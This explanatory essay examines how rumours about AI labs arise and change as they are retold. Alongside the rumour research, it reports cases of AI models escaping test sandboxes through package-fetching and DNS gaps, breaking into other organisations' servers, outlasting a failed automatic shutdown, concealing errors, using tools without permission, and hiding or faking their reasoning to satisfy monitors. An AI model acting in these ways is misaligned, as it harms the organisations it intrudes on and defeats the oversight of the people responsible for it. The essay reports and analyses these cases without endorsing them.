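# How rumours about AI capabilities and escapes form and spread

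## What counts as a rumour, and what AI rumours claim

A rumour is a claim that people pass on before anyone has verified it. Rumours about artificial intelligence mostly concern AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The typical claim is that a lab has built something more dangerous than it admits, or that one of its systems has escaped its control. Outsiders can seldom check such a claim when they first hear it, because the evidence is on the company's own computers. Some of these claims have turned out false, but events of the kind they describe have now happened. In July 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that systems they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

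In *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, a survey of the field, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017) define a rumour as information that nobody has verified at the time of posting. It may later prove true, prove partly or wholly false, or never be settled. They reject the use of "rumour" as a polite word for a falsehood, which is common in everyday speech and found in some research papers. The psychologists DiFonzo and Bordia (2007), in *Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends*, focus on how secure the evidence is. They describe how, in the week after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, people traded explanations of what had destroyed the city. One was that the Allies had used a fine mist of petrol. Another, which was correct, was that the splitting of small particles had released the energy. Both were rumours, since presumably nobody who repeated them could tell which was right.

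Under their full definition, a rumour is an unverified statement, not a question or a private suspicion. It circulates among people who think it useful and want to make sense of an unclear or threatening situation. Many rumours begin with "I heard that", but the definition also covers claims stated as fact and attributed to an official. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news media reported rape and killings in New Orleans on the word of the mayor and the police chief, whose statements later proved unsubstantiated.

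*Misleading Ourselves* (2024) quotes a different definition from Jean-Noël Kapferer, in which a rumour is information that official sources have neither confirmed nor denied. This works fairly well for a flood or an election, because the official source is usually separate from the people in the story. It works badly for an AI lab, because the official source is often the company itself, which under this definition could end a rumour simply by denying it. It seems better to follow DiFonzo and Bordia, and to treat a lab's disclosure (a public statement about its own model or incident) as evidence that may be strong or weak. A one-line denial is weak evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of its July break-in, is much stronger because it came with a dated timeline, a technical report and a separate investigation by two outside groups,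 METR and Redwood Research.

Rumour is related to three terms that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan define in a report for the Council of Europe. Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, disinformation is false information that people knowingly share to cause harm, and mal-information is genuine information that people share to cause harm, often by publishing private material. Applying any of these labels requires knowing whether the information is true, and nobody discussing a rumour knows that. *ElectionRumors2022* (2024), a study of the US midterm elections, points out that a rumour that turns out to be false can then count as misinformation.

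A leak is material that leaves an organisation without permission. Some leaks are mal-information, but an employee who hands a safety report to a journalist may intend no harm. A leaked memo is not a rumour to the reporter who holds it and has checked that it is authentic. Everyone else hears a rumour that somebody at the lab has seen a memo.

Gossip is evaluative talk about individuals, mostly disapproving, that helps people bond and learn a group's rules. Talk about who is feuding with whom at a lab is gossip, while a claim that the lab's next model can break into a bank is a rumour. DiFonzo and Bordia allow for mixtures of the two, and talk about why a safety researcher resigned is often both. They also distinguish rumours from urban legends, which are finished stories with a plot and a moral that turn up in many places with the details changed. A story about a machine that outwits its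 keeper could be an urban legend. A claim that a particular lab's model got onto the internet last weekend is a rumour, with a place and a date that somebody could in principle check.

### Four kinds of AI rumour

One common rumour is that a lab has a hidden model that can do something no public model can. In November 2023, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI researchers had sent the company's board a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not been able to see the letter. The story became associated with a project called Q*. Such claims are hard to refute because nobody outside the lab can test the model. Labs are now known to keep strong models to themselves. OpenAI, for example, attributes most of the July break-in to a research model it had no plans to release. But whether a hidden model has the specific ability a rumour describes is still an open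 question in each case.

An escape rumour claims that a model has got out of the environment or control its developer intended for it. In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, and said it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI said that the models were its own, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Between the two announcements, anyone who passed on a guess that OpenAI's models were responsible would have been spreading a true rumour.

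Rumours of a cover-up claim that something happened and that the company knew and chose to keep quiet. The headline of Collins (2026), *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, makes both claims, which need separate evidence. Dates can easily establish weeks of silence, but not a decision to hide anything. In the Hugging Face case, by OpenAI's own account, one internal team had seen a model reach the internet in late May, while the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of what the models had been doing. If that is accurate, part of the delay arose because the company did not know what some of its own staff knew, which reflects badly on it but is not a cover-up.

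The remaining kind of rumour runs in the opposite direction, claiming that an official warning was staged and that the lab is exaggerating the danger of its product to advertise it. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Euronews (2026), it called too dangerous to release because of how it could help cyberattackers. Tom's Hardware (2026) conceded that the marketing might be "deliberately fearmongering for attention", but also credited Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, with fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities, and called it a good thing that a model could help make software more secure. These points are compatible because a claim of staging is about motive, and a company can welcome the publicity from a warning that is true.

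### The vocabulary of an AI test

A model is a trained system, made up of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. An agent is a model that can take actions such as running commands, writing files or browsing the web. It works step by step until it finishes its task or someone stops it. The difference matters for escape claims because an agent can act on distant computers while its weights stay where they were.

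A test environment, or sandbox, is a computer system that the lab intends to keep isolated. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. Isolation is seldom total. OpenAI's models sometimes needed to install software, so the sandbox had access to an internal service that fetched software packages and was connected to the internet. The models found ways to make the service send requests for them.

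In a red-team exercise, people or models attack a system at its owner's request to find its weak points. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own containment. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A headline could truthfully call this an escape, although the models were doing what OpenAI had asked. Many cybersecurity tests are similarly ambiguous. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a piece of secret text on another machine and tells the model to break in and get it. Breaking in is therefore part of the task, and it becomes a problem when the model breaks into something other than its target.

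Reports of such tests often add that the safeguards were off, which can mean different things. A released product surrounds its model with standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Labs leave out some or all of these when they want to measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the models ran without filters and monitoring but kept their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that Anthropic also uses in some tests. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise the infrastructure around such a test, and found that running the model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold.

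A frightening test result is therefore weak evidence about the chatbot on someone's phone. It is still relevant inside the lab, where the less protected version runs. Both points also apply to tests of unreleased models. Some of these are early versions of products and may not have completed their safety training, and others are research models that the lab never plans to sell.

### What the word "escape" covers

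At least five different events go by the name of escape:

1. A model acts against its instructions inside a test, for instance by using a tool without permission.
2. It reaches the internet from a test environment that its developer believed to be closed.
3. It enters another organisation's computer systems without permission.
4. It copies itself onto machines elsewhere.
5. It keeps running where nobody is able to stop it.

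The list goes from less to more serious, but a model can do something later on the list without having done everything before it. Fortune (2026) reported that the unreleased OpenAI model had on other occasions hacked its way out of its sandbox without entering any other company's systems. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations, but by Anthropic's account none of them deliberately tried to escape. A misconfiguration had given them internet access, although their instructions said they had none. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests otherwise. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder reading, but it also volunteered the damaging detail that the oldest of these models recognised that its target was real and carried on with the attack.

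By early December 2026 the labs had publicly confirmed disobedience inside tests, unplanned internet access and intrusions into other organisations. Disobedience is the most ordinary of these, but it can still attract the most lurid headline. Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) covers six OpenAI disclosures about models that concealed errors, made up information, used tools without permission or tried to get round restrictions. Models gained unplanned internet access more than once. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that, after the July case, another OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address directory.

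*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica (weights, application code and the software environment they run in) on other machines without human supervision. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* divides this into tasks it can test separately, including opening a cloud account, getting weights off a guarded server, and installing a copy that can then copy itself. In experiments for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a study by Palisade Research, agents broke into servers and set up copies there. Euronews gives success rates of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But the agents were following instructions, and an outside security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* knew of nobody who had done it "in the wild"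 with language models running locally.

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of a model copying itself out of a lab on its own initiative. Anthropic states that none of its models did so in the three intrusions. In the Hugging Face case, the agents left code running on other companies' servers, which might look like copying, but the models directing that code were part of OpenAI's own evaluation, which OpenAI could shut down.

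There was likewise no confirmed case of a model running beyond everyone's control. The closest was the September incident. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The failed shutdown is alarming, but the model was far from being beyond everyone's control, since OpenAI eventually stopped the run.

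It is harder to say how much reassurance to take from the lack of confirmations. Confirmation has lagged behind events. The earliest of Anthropic's intrusions dated from April, but the company found them in late July, and the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. A model that had actually escaped might be even harder to notice. But according to the Palisade study, a rogue frontier model would first have to steal or rebuild its own weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. That is difficult to do quietly, though perhaps less so each year as capable models come to run on cheaper machines.

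ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) called the July events a kind of development "once seen only in science fiction". Readers who dismissed the first reports as fiction would have been wrong, as would those who took "broke free" to mean that the models had left OpenAI's computers and were running somewhere on the internet. An escape claim shouldn't be dismissed as fiction or accepted on sight, and there is little point in arguing about whether it is true until it is clear which of the five events it alleges.

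## Why rumours about AI labs start

The best-known account of why rumours start comes from the American psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, who studied the rumours of the Second World War. In 1946 and 1947 they proposed what they called the basic law of rumour, R ~ i × a, in which the amount of rumour in circulation (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i) multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence about it (a).

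The formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, so the result is zero if either factor is zero. If it added them, a trivial subject could produce plenty of rumour as long as it was obscure enough. Hardly anyone outside Anthropic knows how many chairs its offices contain, but there are no rumours about the chairs because nobody cares. There are also no rumours about the price of a ChatGPT subscription, which many people care about, because OpenAI publishes it.

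Multiplying importance by ambiguity also means that secrecy about an important subject should produce more rumour than the same secrecy about an unimportant one. Suppose we could score importance and ambiguity from 0 to 10. Raising ambiguity from 3 to 5 adds 4 units of rumour if importance is 2, and 18 units if importance is 9. A lab that is equally secretive about its office move and its strongest model should therefore face far more rumours about the model.

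Allport and Postman thought ambiguity could come from an absence of news, distrust of the news, or an unwillingness to accept the facts, according to *World War II Rumor Clinics Helped America Battle Wild Gossip*. So a lab can publish a long technical report without reducing the ambiguity, at least among readers who think the company wrote it to sell something.

### How well the formula has held up

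The law is stated more exactly than the evidence supports. Rosnow and Foster, in *The Unravelling of Rumour and Gossip*, point out that Allport and Postman adapted it from Douglas McGregor's 1938 work on what influences people's predictions, not from research on rumours. Researchers then had trouble measuring importance. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in the encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, says that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship, although he accepts that the formula identifies the important variables.

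There is decent evidence that rumours spread more among people to whom the subject is important. In the 1940s Leon Festinger and colleagues studied a housing project where a rumour had spread that a community worker trying to set up a nursery school was a communist. Of the residents with children aged one to five, 62% had heard it, compared with 28% of the others. But parents of small children presumably also talk to each other a lot, so the gap may partly reflect who knew whom.

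For *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion* (1955), Stanley Schachter and Harvey Burdick had the principal of a girls' school abruptly remove four students from their classroom, and planted a rumour linking the removals to some missing examinations. Students passed on the planted rumour far more, and speculated far more about new ones, when the issue was important than when it was relatively unimportant. Schachter and Burdick found no sign that anyone had distorted the planted rumour, which surprised researchers used to laboratory studies of retelling.

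This is good evidence about importance, but it doesn't show that the two factors multiply. The study compared an important issue with a less important one when everyone was confused, and in that case adding the factors predicts the same result as multiplying them. A test would also need groups for whom the situation was clear. In those groups, importance should make hardly any difference if the factors multiply, but as much difference as before if they add.

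Ralph Rosnow later proposed a revision with four factors: general uncertainty, personal anxiety, personal involvement in the outcome, and credulity (how readily people believe the specific rumour). Uncertainty and involvement are close to the original law's ambiguity and importance. Anxiety adds emotion, which the original law ignored. Credulity helps explain why one claim about a secret model catches on while another about the same model does not. It also varies between people. Someone who expects AI to get out of control will readily believe an escape claim, while someone who distrusts the labs may more readily believe that the escape was a publicity stunt.

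The evidence on anxiety includes a small experiment by Walker and Beckerle (1987), *The effect of state anxiety on rumor transmission*. They asked 24 students to retake an examination orally. While waiting, half of the students watched a classmate fail, and the other half reviewed easy sample questions. The more anxious students repeated rumours more eagerly. This result shouldn't carry much weight, because each group had only about a dozen people. Watching someone fail also makes students less certain of their own result, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate anxiety from uncertainty.

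Shibutani argues in *Improvised News* that people who lack authoritative news pool what they know and work out together what is probably going on. Rumours appear when the demand for news exceeds the supply from official channels. On this view, most rumours are honest attempts to understand an unclear situation, though people inevitably fill the gaps with what they already believe. German soldiers invading Belgium in the First World War, for example, had expected no resistance. When they met guerrilla tactics, they concluded that Catholic priests were inciting the population to murder, because they interpreted events through what they had heard of French irregulars in 1870.

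*Rumors Have Rules*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, still uses these older ideas. Its framework for judging how threatening a rumour is takes uncertainty and significance from Allport and Postman, and diminished trust from Shibutani. It also includes the rumour's novelty, its emotional tone and its spreaders' position in a social network. Considering these other factors is probably a more honest use of Allport and Postman's formula than treating it as a law with two measurable quantities.

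### Why AI labs attract rumours

Shibutani's account helps explain why there are so many rumours about AI labs even though they publish so much. A lab may publish hundreds of pages about each model it releases, but outsiders most want to know about the model it has not released, which only its staff and a few chosen testers can use. Staff usually sign confidentiality agreements, so the people best able to correct a rumour may risk their jobs by doing so. Shibutani observed that people want unofficial news more when they know that censorship exists, and a well-known confidentiality agreement probably has a similar effect.

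Importance is rarely low for AI labs. Investors have put enormous sums into them. Andrew Marantz, who investigated OpenAI for The New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, said in an April 2026 podcast interview that its latest funding round was 122 billion dollars (transcribed as StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*, 2026). Other people worry about their jobs, and some worry that the technology will kill them. If the two factors do multiply, labs are in an unusual position, because both stay large for years. Rumours about an earthquake or a murder fade as the facts come in, but AI labs always have another unreleased model for people to speculate about.

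This explains why rumours about AI labs are likely, but someone still has to start each one. Some begin when someone misreads a test report. Others begin when an insider leaks information, an executive drops a hint, or someone makes the story up.

### A leak: Q*

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave little explanation. According to Marantz, investors, Microsoft executives and OpenAI's own employees were very confused. "What did Ilya see?" became a meme in Silicon Valley. It referred to Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and board member who had been the swing vote, and assumed that he had seen something. People badly wanted news, and there was very little official information. Five days after the dismissal, Reuters published a story that seemed to answer the question.

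Two unnamed people said that researchers had sent OpenAI's board a letter about a threat to humanity before Sam Altman's dismissal. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) says the letter was about a secret project named Q*, which had solved mathematics problems at grade-school level. This reportedly reignited tensions over whether Altman was commercialising the technology too fast. One of the sources said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had acknowledged the project and a letter in a memo to staff after Reuters got in touch. OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters. The Information, a technology news site, also reported on the project. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q*, both Reuters and The Information indicated that employees had warned the board about it.

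People soon found further support in things Altman had already said. The day before the dismissal, at a summit in San Francisco, Altman said he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Hetzner suggested that he may have been referring to Q*. Perhaps he was, but the remark would fit almost any promising result.

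The Verge then quoted an unnamed source who denied that the board had received any such letter and said the company's research progress had nothing to do with the firing. One anonymous source was now contradicting two others about a letter that Reuters had not seen. The accounts can be partly reconciled, since researchers could have written a letter, and Murati could have mentioned it to staff, without it reaching the board.

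Meanwhile, outside researchers tried to work out what Q* was from little more than its name. Some guessed that the Q stood for Q-learning, a method in which a program learns which actions earn rewards, and that the asterisk came from A*, a search algorithm from 1968. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute thought the project was probably about high-school mathematics, and pointed to work on mathematical reasoning that OpenAI had already published. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI's researchers were unlikely to have had ideas that others in the field had not. He also saw no evidence that anything OpenAI was developing was on a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. This improvised news was of a fairly high standard because it came from experts who gave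 their reasons.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering and much better at mathematics than its predecessors. Press reports identified it as the result of the project once called Q*, by then code-named Strawberry. So the rumour was right that the project existed and concerned mathematical reasoning. I think it was also right that the work was important, since by January 2025 OpenAI was promoting a series of reasoning models and testing the next one, o3 (Fortune, 2025). The sceptics had been right to suspect that the methods grew out of published research, but this was a poor reason to expect modest results.

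The rumour's other claims have less support. It is still unclear whether the board received a letter, and the suggestion that Q* led to Altman's dismissal looks weak. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos by Sutskever and others that Farrow and Marantz called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Marantz thinks there was no single cause, and that if there had been one simple enough to fit in a tweet, everyone would know it by now. OpenAI announced in 2024 that an outside law firm's investigation had cleared Altman, but Marantz and Farrow found that the firm apparently never wrote a report, so outsiders can't easily check the official version either. The release of o1 did not bear out the claimed threat to humanity, though one product cannot refute a warning about where a line of research could lead.

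The September 2024 release of a model that was good at mathematics confirmed what Reuters' sources had said about mathematics, but not their other claims.

### A hint: Strawberry

In July 2024 Reuters reported, citing one source and internal documents it had reviewed, that OpenAI was working on a project code-named Strawberry. The project aimed to have models plan ahead and navigate the internet reliably enough to do what the company called "deep research". This leak was better supported than the one about Q*, because reporters had seen documents.

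The following month Altman posted a photograph of strawberries in planters, captioned "i love summer in the garden". VentureBeat described followers as giddy that Altman seemed to be acknowledging the rumour. An account that specialises in AI rumours asked, "What other clues do we need?" The chief executive of another AI company also took the picture as a reference to Project Strawberry.

The second clue was an unnamed chatbot that had appeared on a public website where users compare models. Early users thought it reasoned better than GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. When asked, the chatbot replied that it belonged to OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A similar chatbot had appeared on the same site shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, so it was reasonable to infer that another OpenAI release was coming. GPT-4 had been out for nearly 17 months, and some people hoped that Strawberry was GPT-5.

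Strawberry became o1, not GPT-5, which came out only in August 2025. But a major release did follow a month after the photograph, and OpenAI launched a web-browsing agent actually called "deep research" in February 2025. The leaked documents had been a good guide. The photograph added only that Altman knew about the rumour and was happy to play along.

A hint like this suits the person who gives it because it keeps people talking about the product without committing the company to anything. Altman could always have claimed he was only talking about strawberries. In terms of the formula, the hint makes the subject seem more important without making the evidence less ambiguous. An announcement would have reduced the ambiguity and probably ended the speculation.

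The Strawberry rumour doesn't fit well with Rosnow's emphasis on anxiety, because the people spreading it were mostly looking forward to the model. Wartime researchers found few hopeful rumours. Of 1,000 rumours collected in the summer of 1942, they classed 2% as wishes, 25.4% as fears and 65.9% as rumours that set groups against each other. Nobody seems to have done a comparable count for AI, but surely far more than 2% of AI rumours are hopeful ones about the next model.

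Excessive hopes can also start rumours. In January 2025 there were rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved superintelligence. Fortune traced some of the excitement to a post by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough because its reasoning models could produce data for training their successors. Altman told fans to lower their expectations, but his own statements had given them some excuse for expecting too much. That same month he had written that he was confident OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and in an essay the previous September he had called superintelligence possible within "a few thousand days".

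### Inventions, and a mistaken debunking

In April 2026 a post circulated claiming that a former OpenAI manager had told The New Yorker that the company was building portals to summon aliens. IBTimes UK's *Alien Portal Claim Sparks Panic as 'Open AI Manager' Quote Is Debunked* called the claim a hoax and said there was no verified record of the statement in The New Yorker and that the quotation was likely fabricated or misinterpreted.

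A former OpenAI executive really did say, "We're building portals from which we're genuinely summoning aliens." On 11 April, nine days before the post that IBTimes UK reproduced, the podcast host Jon Favreau read the quotation to Marantz as a line from the investigation, according to the StationLM transcript. Marantz answered without disputing the words. The executive was evidently talking about AI, and the "portals" seem to be data centres, since Favreau added that Altman had placed one in the Middle East. The literal reading was false, but an account called UFO mania had every reason to encourage it.

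IBTimes UK noted that OpenAI had issued no statement about extraterrestrial research and that AI researchers do not use the word "portals" professionally. Both points are evidence against actual aliens, but they don't show whether somebody used a colourful metaphor in an interview. Checking that required reading the article where the quotation appeared. People who then repeated the fact-check's claim that the quotation was fake were spreading a false rumour themselves.

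Outright fabrications are easy to find. Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (September 2026) examined AI-generated videos in which a humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown flees from the police through a city. One caption read, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." Another said that the robot had escaped from a hospital and was eventually caught in an alley. The makers had added captions in the style of television news, and sometimes views as if from a helicopter. The videos also contained visible errors, such as a shop called "Policeice" and a road painted with the word "ARECN", with the R upside down.

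Some of the people who shared these videos probably weren't frightened. In one video, the robot overturns a popcorn cart, scores a goal, celebrates, and falls into a flower seller's bicycle cart. Hashtags on the posts included #AIVideo and #cinematic alongside #escape. Shibutani writes that when people are bored and have no urgent need for accurate information, they pass on stories for entertainment without believing them. This fits the videos much better than the importance-times-ambiguity formula does. Lead Stories classes them as "AI-slop", made to go viral by playing on viewers' emotions or curiosity. It matters little to the maker of such a video whether viewers believe it, as long as they watch.

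A fabrication can also begin as open fiction. *Are China's robot soldiers just AI fakes?* (Steinwehr, 2026) describes a video of armed humanoid robots at target practice that spread in February 2026 as evidence that China might be building a robot army. The Indian fact-checkers at BOOM found the video on the Chinese site Bilibili, where a user had uploaded it on 17 February with a disclaimer in red text that the shooting scenes were fictional. Someone on X then captioned it as footage of a shooting test with a robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The rumour started with that caption, and whoever made the video may never have meant to deceive anyone.

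The runaway robots appeared within two months of the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, which may have prompted them. But stories of machines escaping human control are much older. *How Idle Is Idle Talk?* (2007), a review of a century of rumour research, warns against explaining a rumour's meaning only by specific local strains and anxieties, because the same rumour gets adapted for very different audiences. A robot running from the police would probably have attracted viewers whenever software could depict it convincingly.

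### Testimony about models nobody outside can test

The most important current rumour about AI labs is much better sourced than the Q* rumour. On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to these sources, the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. They also said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were reportedly debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

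It is now largely public knowledge that AI labs have stronger models than they sell and have had trouble containing them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three years after the Q* story caused alarm over grade-school mathematics. Unreleased models were also behind the Hugging Face break-in.

The phrase "many employees" is harder to interpret. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and makes it very unlikely that one disgruntled person invented the whole thing. But it is a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than their colleagues do. Some of the sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Axios's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", fits only the more pessimistic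 sources. Within about five hours, Raw Story had published an article with an even gloomier headline, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026).

Neither company's reply to Mills disputed the main claim. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. These replies suggest that the story had some basis, but they don't confirm what any particular model did in any particular test.

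More openness would settle some of this. Outside testers could check whether a given model hides its reasoning, and a staff survey could establish how many employees are worried. But one researcher feared that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and the labs' own staff disagree about this prediction. Because insiders don't know the answer either, a lab that published everything it had would still leave people guessing. This differs from the usual view of Allport and Postman's ambiguity, in which insiders know something that outsiders don't.

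## How a claim changes as it is retold

The Axios story about worried lab employees got a gloomier headline in its first retelling, by Raw Story. Most people hear a rumour after it has been retold many more times.

Psychologists use chain experiments to study how information changes as it is retold. One person passes information to a second, who passes it to a third, and the experimenter compares the versions. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett used this method in *Remembering* (1932). The first participant read a Native American story and wrote it out from memory, and each later participant did the same with the previous person's version. The story became shorter, and his British participants replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones, for example changing canoes to boats.

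In the 1940s Allport and Postman adapted the method to speech. Their 1945 paper appears in Schramm's *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). They projected a picture, and someone described about twenty of its details to a volunteer who couldn't see it. The volunteer repeated the description to a second volunteer, who repeated it to a third, and so on through six or seven people. More than forty groups took part, including students, soldiers, police officials and schoolchildren.

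About 70% of the details disappeared within five or six retellings, which would leave about six of the original twenty. The loss was steepest at the start, and by the end the story was so short that people could repeat it by rote.

### Levelling, sharpening and assimilation

Allport and Postman described three kinds of change, and one of their pictures illustrates all three. In it, a white man on a subway train holds a razor while arguing with a Black man.

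Levelling is the loss of details. The other passengers became "several people sitting and standing in the car", and the separate advertisements became "a lot of advertising". Sharpening is emphasis on the few details that remain. The razor appeared in every version, and in some, one man was threatening the other with it. Assimilation is changing details to fit what the teller expects. In over half of the experiments with this picture, the razor had moved to the Black man's hand by the final report.

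Allport and Postman could not tell whether the white volunteers who moved the razor were hostile to Black people or were just repeating a stereotype. Black volunteers almost always avoided mentioning the men's colour.

The razor finding also changed in the retelling. Elsewhere in the same paper, Allport and Postman wrote that the razor moved in "more than half of our experiments", omitting the words that limited the result to one picture. Later writers cited the study as evidence that racial stereotypes make eyewitnesses misperceive or misremember events. *Effects of racial stereotypes on eyewitness performance* (Treadway and McCloskey, 1989) traced this claim to inaccurate accounts of the study. The volunteers couldn't see the picture they were describing, so they weren't eyewitnesses.

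### What the laboratory leaves out

The volunteers were not allowed to ask questions, which is an obvious weakness because someone who hears in ordinary life that an AI model has escaped can ask who said so or look it up. Allport and Postman admitted this and four other differences from real rumours: the volunteers had an audience, were told to be accurate, repeated the story immediately, and had no personal stake in it. Allport and Postman thought these four differences made the laboratory versions more accurate than real rumours. This is doubtful for the audience, because people gave twice as many details on average without one. Some of the 70% loss may therefore come from speaking in front of a crowd.

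In the school experiment by Schachter and Burdick, by contrast, the planted rumour was not distorted. The girls could question each other freely, which may have helped, but the rumour was also a simple claim, and Allport and Postman had found that short statements change little when retold. The two results are compatible if long accounts shrink quickly and short claims stay mostly the same. Many AI rumours begin as a long technical document that somebody reduces to a sentence, so most of the distortion may happen in the first one or two steps.

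Another objection is that people usually learn from several others, not from one predecessor in a line. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* accepts this criticism but defends simple chains as a way to isolate one influence at a time. It cites an experiment in which people who learned from two demonstrators passed the material on better than people who learned twice from the same one. Readers on social media often see a dozen versions of a claim, which should help them, though not much if all twelve were copied from the same post.

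Allport and Postman concluded that rumour is "never under any circumstances a valid guide for belief or conduct", which is too strong. They argued that when a report proved trustworthy, people had usually had some secure standard of evidence to check it against, and they doubted that such a report should count as a rumour. This makes their conclusion close to true by definition.

### Worry lasts longer than facts

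*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports a more recent experiment that allowed questions. It used 15 chains of up to ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed, and then discussed it with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The conversations were unstructured and had no time limit.

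Much of the content still disappeared. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen came up in the next conversation and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People added seven new pieces along the way, and two survived. After the first two conversations, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step, which is close to the average loss in Allport and Postman's chains.

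The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the information in one chain was missing from another in the first conversations, and 87% was missing by the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding, although both had started from the same six articles.

The overall tone survived better than the facts. Statements that triclosan was harmful disappeared more slowly than statements that it was safe, so the balance became more negative. More worried speakers tended to drop reassuring statements and emphasise dangers, while less worried speakers tended to do the opposite. This correlation was fairly weak (0.25), and the researchers measured worry after the conversations, which could themselves have affected it.

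Moussaïd and colleagues describe the effect on the listener with a simple equation:

new concern = old concern + s × (message − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 to 1. The message's value is the number of negative statements divided by the total number of positive and negative statements, and s is the listener's openness to influence, estimated at 0.45. If someone with a concern of 0.3 hears a message of 0.8, their concern rises to 0.3 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.53. They then retell the story to fit their new level of concern, and the next listener adjusts in turn.

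In computer simulations of longer chains, most messages became strongly negative or strongly positive after 50 retellings. Simulated groups of like-minded people pulled even a neutral message towards the view they already held. The chains of real people stopped at ten, so these results come only from a model. If the model is roughly right, one disclosure by an AI lab could be taken as proof of an escape in one community and proof of a publicity stunt in another, without anyone in either lying.

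Gaissmaier and Moussaïd later studied with other colleagues whether stress makes this worse. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, analysed results from 141 people. About half gave a mock job-application speech and then did mental arithmetic, both in front of two interviewers who showed no emotion. The others did a quiet version of the same tasks. Everyone then read the triclosan articles and wrote a message to inform another person.

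Reading the articles raised concern by 11 points on a 100-point scale in the stressed group, compared with 23 in the control group. In the articles, 36% of statements were negative. This share rose to 43% in the control group's messages but only to 37% in the stressed group's. Participants who were more concerned about triclosan before reading the articles tended to write more negative messages afterwards. This is better evidence than the 2015 correlation that prior views shape retelling.

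By contrast, people who reported more stress at the time were more concerned about triclosan, and those who arrived feeling stressed wrote more negative messages. Popovic and colleagues note that the feeling faded soon after the speech, while levels of the stress hormone cortisol stayed high. They suggest that the body's response to a threat that has passed may turn attention away from bad news.

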